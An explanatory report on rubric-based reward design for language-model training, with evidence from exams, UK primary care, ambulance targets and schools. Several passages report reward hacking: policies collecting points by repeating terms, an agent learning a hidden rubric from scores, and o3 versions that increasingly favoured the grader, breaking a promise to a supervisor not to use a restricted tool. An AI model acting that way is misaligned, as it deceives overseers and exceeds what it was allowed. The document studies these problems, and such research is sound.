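Randomly removing criteria does little when several of them reward the same thing. One RubricHub rubric, for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow (a partly dislocated elbow), has 16 criteria, three of which reward saying that the injury becomes rare in older children. If each of the three is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped in 0.5³ = 12.5% of steps, and at least one still rewards the statement in the other 87.5%.

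*Block dropout* removes such copies together, so the whole requirement disappears half the time. A program groups criteria by similar wording before training. At the same dropout rate, this raised the 8B models' late scores by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Scores rose at all three model sizes in both subjects. However, the 2.8-point gain for the 4B model in medicine compares the later run of each method, and in the earlier pair of runs, independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

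No form of dropout fixes a bad criterion. The same elbow rubric gives points for the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and for using two synonymous medical terms at least twice each. A policy that repeats these terms on every prompt of this kind will still earn points about half the time. *RubricArmor* (2026) improves the rubrics themselves. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with its rubrics as the reward had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval that was 6.6% higher, in relative terms, than with rubrics from the best rival generator. Adding criteria during training also changes the target, but a person or a model has to write them.

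### Reweighting instead of dropping

POW3R, which Tyagi and colleagues introduced in 2026, adjusts the weights openly, as the economic theory seems to recommend. It gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish among the responses to a prompt. If a share p of responses meets a yes-or-no criterion, the variance of the verdicts is p(1 − p). A criterion that 8 of 16 responses meet has a variance of 0.25, and one that 15 meet has a variance of about 0.06, so the first gains weight relative to the second.

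In *Rubric Dropout*'s medical test, POW3R had the lowest late score, 27.0 compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. The stronger judge also rejected more of what the training judge credited. One possible reason is that responses differ most on a criterion while the policy is learning a trick for meeting it, so POW3R would add weight to that criterion as the trick spreads.

The comparison is not quite fair to POW3R. The original method balances weights within categories of criteria and smooths them over time. The test version could not balance by category because RubricHub has no category labels, and it updated the weights immediately from each group's verdicts instead of smoothing them. It was also run only once, and its deficit of 1.2 points is smaller than the difference between the two 4B runs.

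*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that POW3R scored 0.9 points higher than plain GRPO on average at meeting rubric criteria. The paper's own method beat plain GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8. It uses a statistical technique from exam design to estimate how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates strong responses from weak ones. Its median response was also shorter than plain GRPO's in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, so reweighting doesn't have to encourage padding. But answers can get worse even as their rubric scores rise, as the medical experiments with the weighted sum found. These results don't settle whether reweighting or dropping holds up better late in training.

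### Learning a hidden rubric

A rubric's scores can be predictable even when the rubric is hidden from the policy. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the policy receives only the question, while the judge also receives the rubric and a source passage. The policy still learns from its scores what the rubric rewards.

Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, measured how quickly an AI agent can do this on purpose. In the task they designed at the research group Fulcrum, the agent writes instructions for a poetry-writing model. A judge scores the poems against a hidden rubric, and the agent sees the scores, revises its instructions and tries again within a fixed budget of scores. The researchers tested four models as agents against five judges and rated each result by

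$$\hat{S} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score with no guidance}}{\text{score when shown the rubric} - \text{score with no guidance}}$$

Average results improved as the budget grew. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote poems for a judge whose rubric was modeled on Milton. It tried several styles, looked for features common to the high-scoring poems, added them one at a time, and then removed some to check whether they mattered. It closed 91% of the gap to a policy that could read the rubric, using 478 of its 1,000 scores. The GRPO runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* needed far more.

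This is strong evidence against relying on secrecy alone, though learning may have been easier in this setting than elsewhere. Each judge used one rubric throughout, and the rubrics gave partial credit, so every partial discovery raised the score. All five judges scored poetry, and Girit and colleagues chose the Milton run as an illustration. Girit and colleagues didn't randomize the criteria. Randomizing them would make each score less informative, but an agent could still average many scores to learn which features raise them.

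### Models that guess what the grader wants

A more capable model may not need to learn each rubric separately if it has a general habit of working out what graders reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit, which they call *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

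A model trying to please the grader usually behaves like one trying to help the user, so the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents say that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. The second copy's documents reverse those preferences. If both copies follow the grader, their code will differ in style.

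They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during training. Their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

In another test, the model was asked to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, which it needed to finish a task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership valued finishing the task.

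| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. In related work, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models also reasoned more about the wider situation, beyond the task itself, over the course of this kind of training.

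None of these tests used rubric dropout or the medical rubrics, and the strength of the trend varied between coding tests. But they show a limit of unpredictable scoring. Dropping criteria makes a fixed trick earn reward less often, but it doesn't reduce the reward for guessing the grader's preferences and may even increase it, since a model that guesses well can adapt to whichever criteria apply. Højmark and colleagues also expect this guessing to be hard to train away, because a model that guesses correctly earns the same reward as one that shares the developer's aims.

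### Fairness to the people scored

When people are being scored, unpredictability also raises a question of fairness. Suppose a student earns 80 for argument and 40 for evidence, and a coin toss determines which part counts for 70% of the mark and which for 30%. The same essay gets either 68 or 52, so with a pass mark of 60, the toss determines whether the student passes. Using one toss for the whole class keeps the marks comparable, as sharing the dropped criteria does in GRPO, but it still favors students who are strong in the chosen part.

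Students and clinicians deserve to know how they will be scored, because their careers or income depend on the result and they need to decide what to work on. In Lazear's model, secrecy can hurt struggling students most, since they may give up on the whole course. An unseen exam is an acceptable compromise because the syllabus is public and only the questions are secret. A health service could likewise publish every standard it might check and choose at random which ones to audit. Keeping the standards secret would be much harder to defend, because clinicians also use them to decide how to treat patients.

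A language model has no career or income at stake and no claim like a person's to know in advance how it will be scored, so developers can vary its score freely. The people who rely on the model have an interest in knowing what it was trained to do. A developer using Rubric Dropout can meet that interest by publishing all the criteria and their weights, while still choosing at random which criteria count at each step.

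## Do the severity weights themselves change behavior?

A rubric's published weights show what the developer meant to reward, but other weights might have produced the same model. Research on prediction suggests that exact weights hardly matter, but research on incentives suggests that they can determine whether people do the work or cheat.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed attempts to predict outcomes such as students' grades from several measurements. Statisticians normally fit the weight on each measurement to past data. Dawes and a colleague instead drew the weights at random, fixing only their signs so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in the student's favor. They built 10,000 such formulas for each problem and also tried equal weights. The table gives the correlations between prediction and outcome.

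| Outcome predicted | Human judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades of Illinois psychology students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Psychosis rather than neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges, and equal weights beat the fitted ones in two of the three cases. Fitted weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes puts the minimum at 15 to 20 observations per measurement, and the Illinois study had 9, with 90 students and 10 measurements.

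Crude weights work because different weighted sums of the same measurements usually rank people in much the same order. Take two measurements X and Y with equal spread and a correlation of r. The correlation between the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y is

$$\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}$$

When the correlation between the measurements is r = 0, the two totals correlate at 0.80, the figure Dawes gives. With r = 0.5 they correlate at 0.93. But Dawes notes that the result depends on the measurements not being negatively correlated. With r = −0.5 the totals correlate at only 0.50, with r = −0.8 they are uncorrelated, and with r = −1 they rank everyone in opposite orders.

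Optimizing a score can produce that negative correlation. When students don't know the formula, the able ones tend to do well on everything. When students know it and have limited time, more work on one part means less on another, and the weights determine which part gets less. Dawes's findings are therefore weak evidence about training, though they are good evidence about scores that nobody is trying to raise.

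In one of Dawes's examples, Denver's police needed a new bullet, and researchers scored the candidates on stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. They used equal weights because the policymakers couldn't agree on any others. All but eight of the bullets were inferior to some rival, and Dawes notes that any weights would have led to one of those eight. So the weights couldn't cause a plainly bad choice, but they did determine which of the eight the police would carry. A policy under training also ends up choosing among responses that are hard to improve in every respect at once.

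### Making cheating unprofitable

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a choice of weights can draw effort into real work. In their example, a teacher grades a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour spent on cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. Cheating is thus the quickest way to raise either score. If scores rise in proportion to effort, the hour is worth the following to the final grade:

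| Weights (test, homework) | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60%, 40% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 70%, 30% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 90%, 10% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Moving from 50% to 60% doesn't change the student's behavior, because studying is still the best strategy, but moving to 70% makes the student switch from only studying to only cheating. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would conclude that the weights don't matter.

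No weights can make a student prefer studying if cheating and copying produce the same results in less time. To match one hour of study, a student needs 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying. That takes 1 hour and 20 minutes in total, longer than studying, so some weights make studying the better choice. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, matching an hour of study would take only 48 minutes, and the student would prefer to cheat and copy under any weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such cases no other grading rule would lead the student to study either, provided that a better result on one part never lowers the grade and some improvement always raises it.

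The theorem is relevant to the dispute over adding up the points because, if its model applied to rubrics, any such rule that drew effort into real work could be replaced by a weighted sum with well-chosen weights. But the model's scores rise smoothly with effort, and a yes-or-no flag does not. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies pass-or-fail decisions, where people put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability and may not fully understand the rule. Someone safely above the passing threshold has no reason to do more, however large the weight.

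The model could explain why changing weights may fail in medical training. Suppose a unit of training on clinical reasoning makes a policy meet each of five criteria 2 percentage points more often, while a unit spent learning to mention the right terms raises any one of them by 20 points. Mentioning terms can then match the gains from reasoning with half the training (5 × 2/20 = 0.5), so no weights on those five criteria would favor reasoning. This would fit the control in which reweighting left appropriateness at 25.3, although nobody has measured these rates. The fix would be to stop the judge from giving credit for terms alone, or to add criteria that only reasoning can meet.

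Kleinberg and Raghavan show that which weights work depends on how much effort is available and how quickly the returns to extra effort shrink. Both could change as a policy improves, so even if good weights exist and a developer checks them at the start of training, they might fail later.

### Negative marking

Multiple-choice exams offer the simplest case of a weight that changes the best thing to do. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −c for a wrong answer. A student whose answer has a probability p of being right expects

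$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

points from it. This is above zero only if p > c/(1 + c).

| Deduction for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

On a four-option question, a blind guess gains nothing on average if a wrong answer loses 1/3 of a point. The penalty doesn't discourage informed guessing, since a student who can rule out one option gains 1/9 of a point on average by guessing among the other three. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists exams that use or have used such penalties, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE.

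Students respond to deductions for wrong answers, but their responses depend on more than what they know. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores*, studied Chile's national college entrance exam before and after it dropped its deduction. Women had skipped more questions than men, and the change shrank that gap by 70%. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 1/3 of a point, a student who is 40% sure of an answer gives up 0.2 points on average by leaving the question blank. The deduction therefore made the exam partly a measure of willingness to take risks.

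### Teaching models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the same arithmetic to AI. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" can never score higher than a guess. Of ten popular benchmarks it reviews, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gives only partial credit. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

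*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but deducting a twelfth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the order.

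Severity weights can affect training just as sharply. Suppose a policy answers one question eight times, with one lucky guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". With no deduction for errors, GRPO gives "I don't know" an advantage of −0.38, the same as a wrong guess. With a deduction of 1 point, "I don't know" gets +0.90 and each wrong guess gets −0.54. Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as deducting points for errors. Scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 for right, blank and wrong are the scores 1, 0 and −3 with 3 added and the result divided by 4, so GRPO assigns the same advantages under both.

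Kalai and colleagues also tested whether models adjust their behavior when the instructions state how errors are scored. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four models from 2025 and deducted 1 point per error. In the last column, each model also answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed.

| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, with the double check |
|---|---|---|---|
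| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score. GPT-5-mini responded even more strongly to being told that errors carried no penalty: it declined 1.5% of questions, compared with 63.2% when scoring wasn't mentioned. But the models adjusted too little when the penalties were large. At deductions of 3 and 9 points, all four models in the table scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by never answering.

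This is strong evidence that a stated weight changes what a model does. It is less direct evidence about training, because nobody retrained a model with a different deduction. The incentives make it plausible that past grading taught models to guess, but no controlled experiment supports this yet.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the deduction for a wrong answer, because the right deduction depends on how the answer will be used. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for an elevator. If the deduction is hidden, a model has no basis for choosing between a bold answer and a careful one, and no imperfect model will be best under every deduction. Medical rubrics also hide their weights. The policy can learn from its rewards how cautious to be on average, but not which questions call for more caution.

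### Weights for classes of error

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) chose severity weights that would rank translation systems consistently and still tell them apart. Professional translators marked every error in the output of leading systems as major, minor or neutral. The researchers fixed a minor error at 1 point and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. They settled on 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to distinguish systems, although the standard they were adapting recommended 10. A minor punctuation error counts as 0.1 points, and a segment too garbled to analyze counts as 25.

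The scheme has no "critical" class because its designers expected translators to disagree about which errors belonged in it. The designers also told translators to mark at most five errors per segment, so a sixth major error adds no penalty.

Setting the weight for major errors at 5 hardly affects how systems rank. Recalculating the English-to-German results with a weight of 1 (and scaling the weight for garbled segments to match) swaps only two pairs of neighboring systems. A weight of 10 produces a tie and no swaps. Systems that make more major errors also tend to make more minor ones, which is the condition under which Dawes's result holds. A developer can't infer from these rankings which weight would train the best translator.

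The American Translators Association uses a steeper scale for its certification exam. Graders assign 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points to an error based on how much it harms the reader's understanding or use of the text, and a passage with 18 or more points fails. A single 16-point error is not enough to fail a passage, but a second error worth 2 or more points is.

US nursing-home inspections grade problems by how severe they are and how far they extend. The points feed into each home's public star rating:

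| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for no more than minimal harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential for more than minimal harm | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Actual harm | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Immediate jeopardy to health or safety | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Some of these values are higher when the problem counts as substandard care. This scale preserves much of the marginal deterrence that a single flag destroys, since letting a problem spread or worsen nearly always adds points. The inspector's choice of class also matters a great deal. Moving an isolated problem from "actual harm" to "immediate jeopardy" adds 30 points, however large or small the actual difference is.

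Inspectors seem to lean toward leniency. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2008 that about 15% of federal check inspections found at least one problem in the two most serious classes that state inspectors had failed to cite. The points used in the star ratings can't be the cause, because the ratings began only at the end of that year. Fines and other penalties already depended on the classes, though, and some inspectors may have missed the problems.

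PSI 90, a US hospital safety score, combines ten kinds of complication, such as pressure ulcers and sepsis after surgery, using weights based partly on estimated harm. The earlier version weighted each complication by how common it was. In 2016 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality began multiplying that weight by an estimate of the harm the complication causes, based on what happens to patients afterward and how bad each outcome is. In principle, estimated harm is a better basis for an incentive than stable rankings. But a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the new weights, because the agency changed the list of complications at the same time and US hospitals had just switched to a new system of diagnosis codes.

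### Training on different severity weights

Translation also offers the closest direct test in model training. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to translate English into French. An automatic checker, xCOMET, marked errors in each translation and labeled them minor, major or critical. Each word's reward depended on its label. The researchers changed only the rewards assigned to the labels between runs. The last column shows COMET-22, an automatic measure of translation quality.

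| Rewards | Correct word | Minor error | Major error | Critical error | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
| Yes or no | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard severity weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Standard weights, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Gentle steps | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Gentle steps, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

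Every graded table, including the reversed ones, gives a correct word the highest score and a critical error the lowest. With the standard weights, the score drops by 1 point from a correct word to a minor error and by 20 points from a major error to a critical one. The reversed weights swap these two drops.

The choice of numbers matters, since quality ranged over almost five points. But in the comparison most relevant to severity, penalizing a critical error 25 times as heavily as a minor one gave a result only 0.10 points better than penalizing both equally. Neither weighting improved on the model before this training.

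Ramos and colleagues attribute the success of their preferred table to its smooth steps, but the reversed version has steps of the same sizes and did no better than yes-or-no rewards. The tables also differ in their reward for a correct word, which ranges from −1 to 25 and may affect the length of the model's translations. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of severity from that of rewarding correct words. Its measures also rate overall quality and don't count critical errors, which severity weights should reduce.

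Steeper weights did change the mix of errors in the *ClaimDiff-RL* captions, where false claims fell and omissions rose. The two results are compatible, because a model that can reduce one kind of error by making more of another will respond to their relative weights, and an average quality score may not show this shift.

### Replacing points with evidence

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* drops assigned points altogether. Its method, Rubric Response Theory, treats each verdict as evidence about a single hidden quality z. If criterion j has difficulty b and discrimination a (how sharply it separates responses), the probability that a response meets it is

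$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j\,(z-b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. The reward is the value of z that best explains the response's whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior belief that most responses are near the average.

Consider three criteria with equal discrimination and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. The estimates assume a standard normal prior.

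| Criteria met | Points in a plain sum | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 2 | 0.34 |
| Medium and hard | 2 | 0.25 |
| Hard only | 1 | −0.25 |
| Easy only | 1 | −0.34 |

Among better responses, missing the easy criterion lowers the score more than missing the hard one, because good responses rarely miss the easy one. Among poorer responses, meeting the hard criterion raises the score more than meeting the easy one. How much a verdict counts therefore depends on the rest of the response. The paper proves that when criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points can extract the most information at every level of quality.

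The practical gains are modest. The 1.7-point advantage over fixed points came with Qwen3.5-4B as the policy. On most of the harder medical and science criteria, the gain was between 2.8 and 5.6 percentage points. With two other models, the overall difference was close to zero (−0.2 and +0.1), and each condition had only one training run. Setting the difficulties from recent pass rates, with equal discrimination throughout, gave little or no gain over fixed points, so the benefit seems to depend on the network's reading of the criteria. A firmer advantage is that the method needs fewer judgments. It came within 0.1 points of ordinary training while judging only the most informative half of the criteria.

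A more fundamental limit is that the method measures how informative a verdict is, not how much harm a failure does. It assumes that a better response is more likely to meet every criterion. Gaming undermines that assumption, because a policy can improve on twenty minor items while no longer referring sick children to hospital. The referral verdict would then carry little information about the other verdicts, and the method could give it less influence. POW3R's weights have a similar weakness.

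### A trial that could settle it

Weights seem to matter most when the optimizer has to choose, for example between answering and abstaining or between accuracy and completeness, and when the change in weight is large enough to change which option scores higher. Smaller changes may have no effect. A useful trial would therefore test a wide range of weights, since the existing medical control tried only one new setting.

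Researchers could take medical prompts for which physicians have identified one decisive criterion, such as an emergency referral, and give that criterion 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the rubric's points in separate training runs. The criteria, judge and training algorithm would stay the same. A matching set of runs would give the same share to a randomly chosen criterion from the same rubric, to check whether any lopsided rubric changes training. Physicians who had not seen the rubrics would then judge whether responses to new cases got the decision right. Three runs per setting would make 30 runs, or about 4.6 million scored responses at the scale of the runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

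When the decisive criterion carries more than 50% of the weight, a response that misses it can never outscore one that meets it. If decisions get worse because points on other criteria make up for missing the decisive one, they should improve by the time the weight passes 50%, but only when the weight is on the right criterion. If decisions still get worse at 90%, the likelier causes are the wording of the criteria, a judge that credits empty mentions, or the yes-or-no flag. A 90% weight doesn't necessarily prevent the model from learning the other criteria. When every response in a group makes the referral, that criterion cancels out of the comparison, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the remaining 10% of the points back up to full strength.

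## Does effort move from the work to the score in hospitals and schools?

Governments have attached points and targets to people's work for decades, sometimes across a whole country. People can respond by neglecting work that doesn't count toward the score, by pushing borderline cases over a cutoff, or by recording good work they didn't do. Researchers have found all three responses, often alongside real improvement, but their studies seldom had a clean comparison group.

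### Paid and unpaid care in general practice

In 2004, the UK launched the Quality and Outcomes Framework, the scheme behind the blood pressure payments described earlier. It made up to 25% of family doctors' income depend on 146 indicators, according to Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*. In 2007, a full score was worth about £31,000 per doctor. Most clinical indicators had an upper limit above which the scheme paid nothing extra, as is still the case.

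*Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell et al., 2009) reviewed patient records at 42 practices, twice before the pay-for-performance scheme began and twice after. On a 100-point quality scale, asthma care rose from 70 in 2003 to 84 in 2005, and diabetes care rose from 70 to 81. Both improved faster than they had before the scheme. Heart disease care rose from 76 to 85, but it had already been improving at about that pace. By 2007, progress had slowed for all three conditions, and the parts of asthma and heart disease care that the scheme did not reward had gotten worse.

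Doran and colleagues studied a larger sample of 653,500 patients at 148 practices. They followed 23 paid and 19 unpaid activities, projected each one's trend from the three years before the scheme's preparatory year, and compared the projection with what happened. The table gives four examples, chosen to show how mixed the results were.

| Activity | Patients covered, 2002–03 | Projected, 2006–07 | Actual, 2006–07 |
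|---|---|---|---|
| Paid: recording whether stroke patients smoke | 35% | 71% | 83% |
| Paid: testing cholesterol in diabetes | 76% | 96% | 93% |
| Unpaid: testing cholesterol in peripheral arterial disease | 31% | 64% | 54% |
| Unpaid: recording weight in osteoarthritis | 57% | 70% | 77% |

In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities exceeded their trend, but by the third year only 14 did. Unpaid activities stayed on trend at first, but by the third year unpaid measurements such as blood tests were 5.6 percentage points below trend on average. Most were still improving, so "neglect" here mainly means that unpaid care improved more slowly than expected.

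Among the paid activities, the easiest ones improved most. Five of the six biggest increases were for recording smoking status, which takes one question and is checked only by the practice. Some doctors had probably already been asking without recording the answer. The unpaid prescribing activities mostly involved avoiding unsafe drugs, and Doran and colleagues suggest that a scheme focused on doing recommended things may have drawn attention away from safety. Medical rubrics dominated by presence criteria have a similar imbalance.

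The projection is the weak point because every practice joined the scheme at once, leaving no untreated group for comparison, and improvement often slows as performance approaches 100%. Doran and colleagues checked their method by predicting the last year before the scheme from the two years before that, and found only small errors. When a critic doubted that the payments had caused the shift, Doran (2011) replied in *sad fact widely known* that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if doctors had started ranking the paid activities higher just when payment began.

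In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The table gives the median difference from the earlier trend, in percentage points.

| Indicators | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never paid | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

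All the figures in the middle row come from Doran and colleagues, so the row doesn't independently confirm the neglect. The last row is the most striking, but it may reflect paperwork as much as care. For example, doctors rarely recorded advice about pregnancy for women with epilepsy before they were paid for it, and they may have kept giving it after they stopped recording it.

Patient outcomes were mixed. Emergency admissions for conditions the scheme covered fell relative to other avoidable admissions, by 2.7% in the first year and 7.7% by the third, although other policies could have contributed. Deaths from those conditions fell no faster than expected from a comparison with other countries.

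In *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching*, Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández (2025) challenge the idea that the tasks compete for doctors' effort. A practice at the upper limit on payment for one task has little reason to change its effort there when the pay for a second task changes, so the economists compare such practices with those not at the limit. If two tasks competed, cutting the pay for one would free up effort, and practices away from the limit would do more of the other. The economists found no pair of tasks that behaved this way in 2011. Some pairs rose and fell together, as you would expect if a nurse who calls in a patient for a blood test can also check their blood pressure.

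These results don't contradict the finding of neglect. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández compared paid tasks with one another, seven years after the scheme began, when practices had hired more nurses. Doran and colleagues compared paid with unpaid tasks in the first three years. The multitask model predicts the most neglect when working hours are fixed, which they were not here. Overall, the evidence indicates a small amount of neglect and a real but partly clerical gain.

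### Eight minutes

UK ambulance services were told to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within 8 minutes, which turns each of these calls into a yes-or-no flag. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares England with countries that had the same target but different consequences for missing it. England publicly rated each service from zero to three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time got no stars, and its chief executive could lose their job.

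The table counts the English services that met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 in the second.

| Standard | Role in the star rating | 2000–01 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | key target | 19 | 25 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | none | 1 | 1 |
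| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | minor target, then dropped | 13 | 7 |

The services improved most where failure carried the heaviest penalty, and did worse on a standard once that standard no longer counted. Wales had the 8-minute target but no star ratings. It never met the target, and its government lowered the requirement to 65% and then 60%. Scotland also stayed below 60%, though its deadline for meeting the target came years later. The target alone evidently did little, and the threat of public failure seems to have driven the change in England.

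Part of the change in ambulance response times came from staff "correcting" the records of late arrivals to 8 minutes or less. In an ordinary record of response times, the number of calls declines unevenly from minute to minute, with no jump at 8 minutes. Inspectors found jumps or spikes at that point at about a third of English services. They used the number of calls logged between 7 and 8 minutes to predict the number between 8 and 9, and most of the suspicious cases had fewer calls than predicted.

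The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, compared with overall improvements of up to 20%. On those figures, most of the gain was real. But each service also decided for itself which calls counted as life-threatening, a potentially larger problem that the figures don't cover. The share of calls classed as life-threatening varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified late calls as less urgent, though inspectors found hard proof only once. About three years after inspectors named Wiltshire's service among the worst offenders, its control room was still changing times, for nearly 600 life-threatening calls in 16 months.

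Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, explain why performance converges on a target. Organizations just short of it have a reason to improve, while those well past it can get worse without penalty. Under an 8-minute target, an ambulance service gets credit for cutting a response from 8 minutes 20 seconds to 7 minutes 50, but not for cutting one from 13 minutes to 9, although the second patient gains far more time.

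The medical benefit of arriving sooner does not change abruptly at a cutoff. Of Scottish cardiac arrest patients whom ambulances reached within 14 minutes, 6% survived to leave hospital. Researchers estimated that reaching them all within 8 or 5 minutes would raise this to between 8% and 10%. The second target, at 14 or 19 minutes, restored some of the marginal deterrence that a single cutoff removes, because a crew that had missed the first target still had a reason to hurry.

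England later redesigned its ambulance targets. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, some less urgent patients had been waiting several hours because no target covered them. For the most urgent calls, the clock now stops when the right vehicle arrives. Previously, a paramedic on a motorcycle could stop it even if the patient needed a stretcher. Since 2017 the main standard for these calls has also been an average response time of 7 minutes, so every minute saved counts, whether the ambulance would have taken 6 minutes or 13.

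Blood pressure targets produce similar crowding without anyone falsifying a record. If a patient's readings are above the target half the time, a doctor who takes a second reading whenever the first is too high will record a pass 75% of the time instead of 50%, with no change in the patient. Repeating a high reading is also good medicine, so the doctor's motive is hard to judge.

When the framework temporarily set a stricter target for younger patients, doctors put more effort into both treatment and the score. In the records of 107,148 people, prescribing of blood pressure drugs rose by 1.2 percentage points, and repeat testing after a first reading that missed the target rose by 8.8 points. The share of patients recorded as exactly on the new target rose by 3.1 points to 16.6%. Ho and colleagues also report that the readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than those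 taken at other times of year.

### Pupils near the passing mark

Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, American schools were judged mainly by the share of pupils who scored at or above a "proficient" mark. A rise in a pupil's score therefore generally improved the school's result only if it brought the pupil up to that mark.

Suppose the pass mark is 200, and a pupil's score on the day varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 10. Extra teaching raises any pupil's expected score by 2 points.

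| Expected score | Chance of passing before | Chance of passing after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| 180 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| 190 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 |
| 200 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
| 210 | 84.1% | 88.5% | 4.4 |
| 220 | 97.7% | 98.6% | 0.9 |

The pass rate makes a lesson worth more than 60 times as much for the pupil at 200 as for the pupil at 170, while a rule based on average scores would make it worth the same for every pupil.

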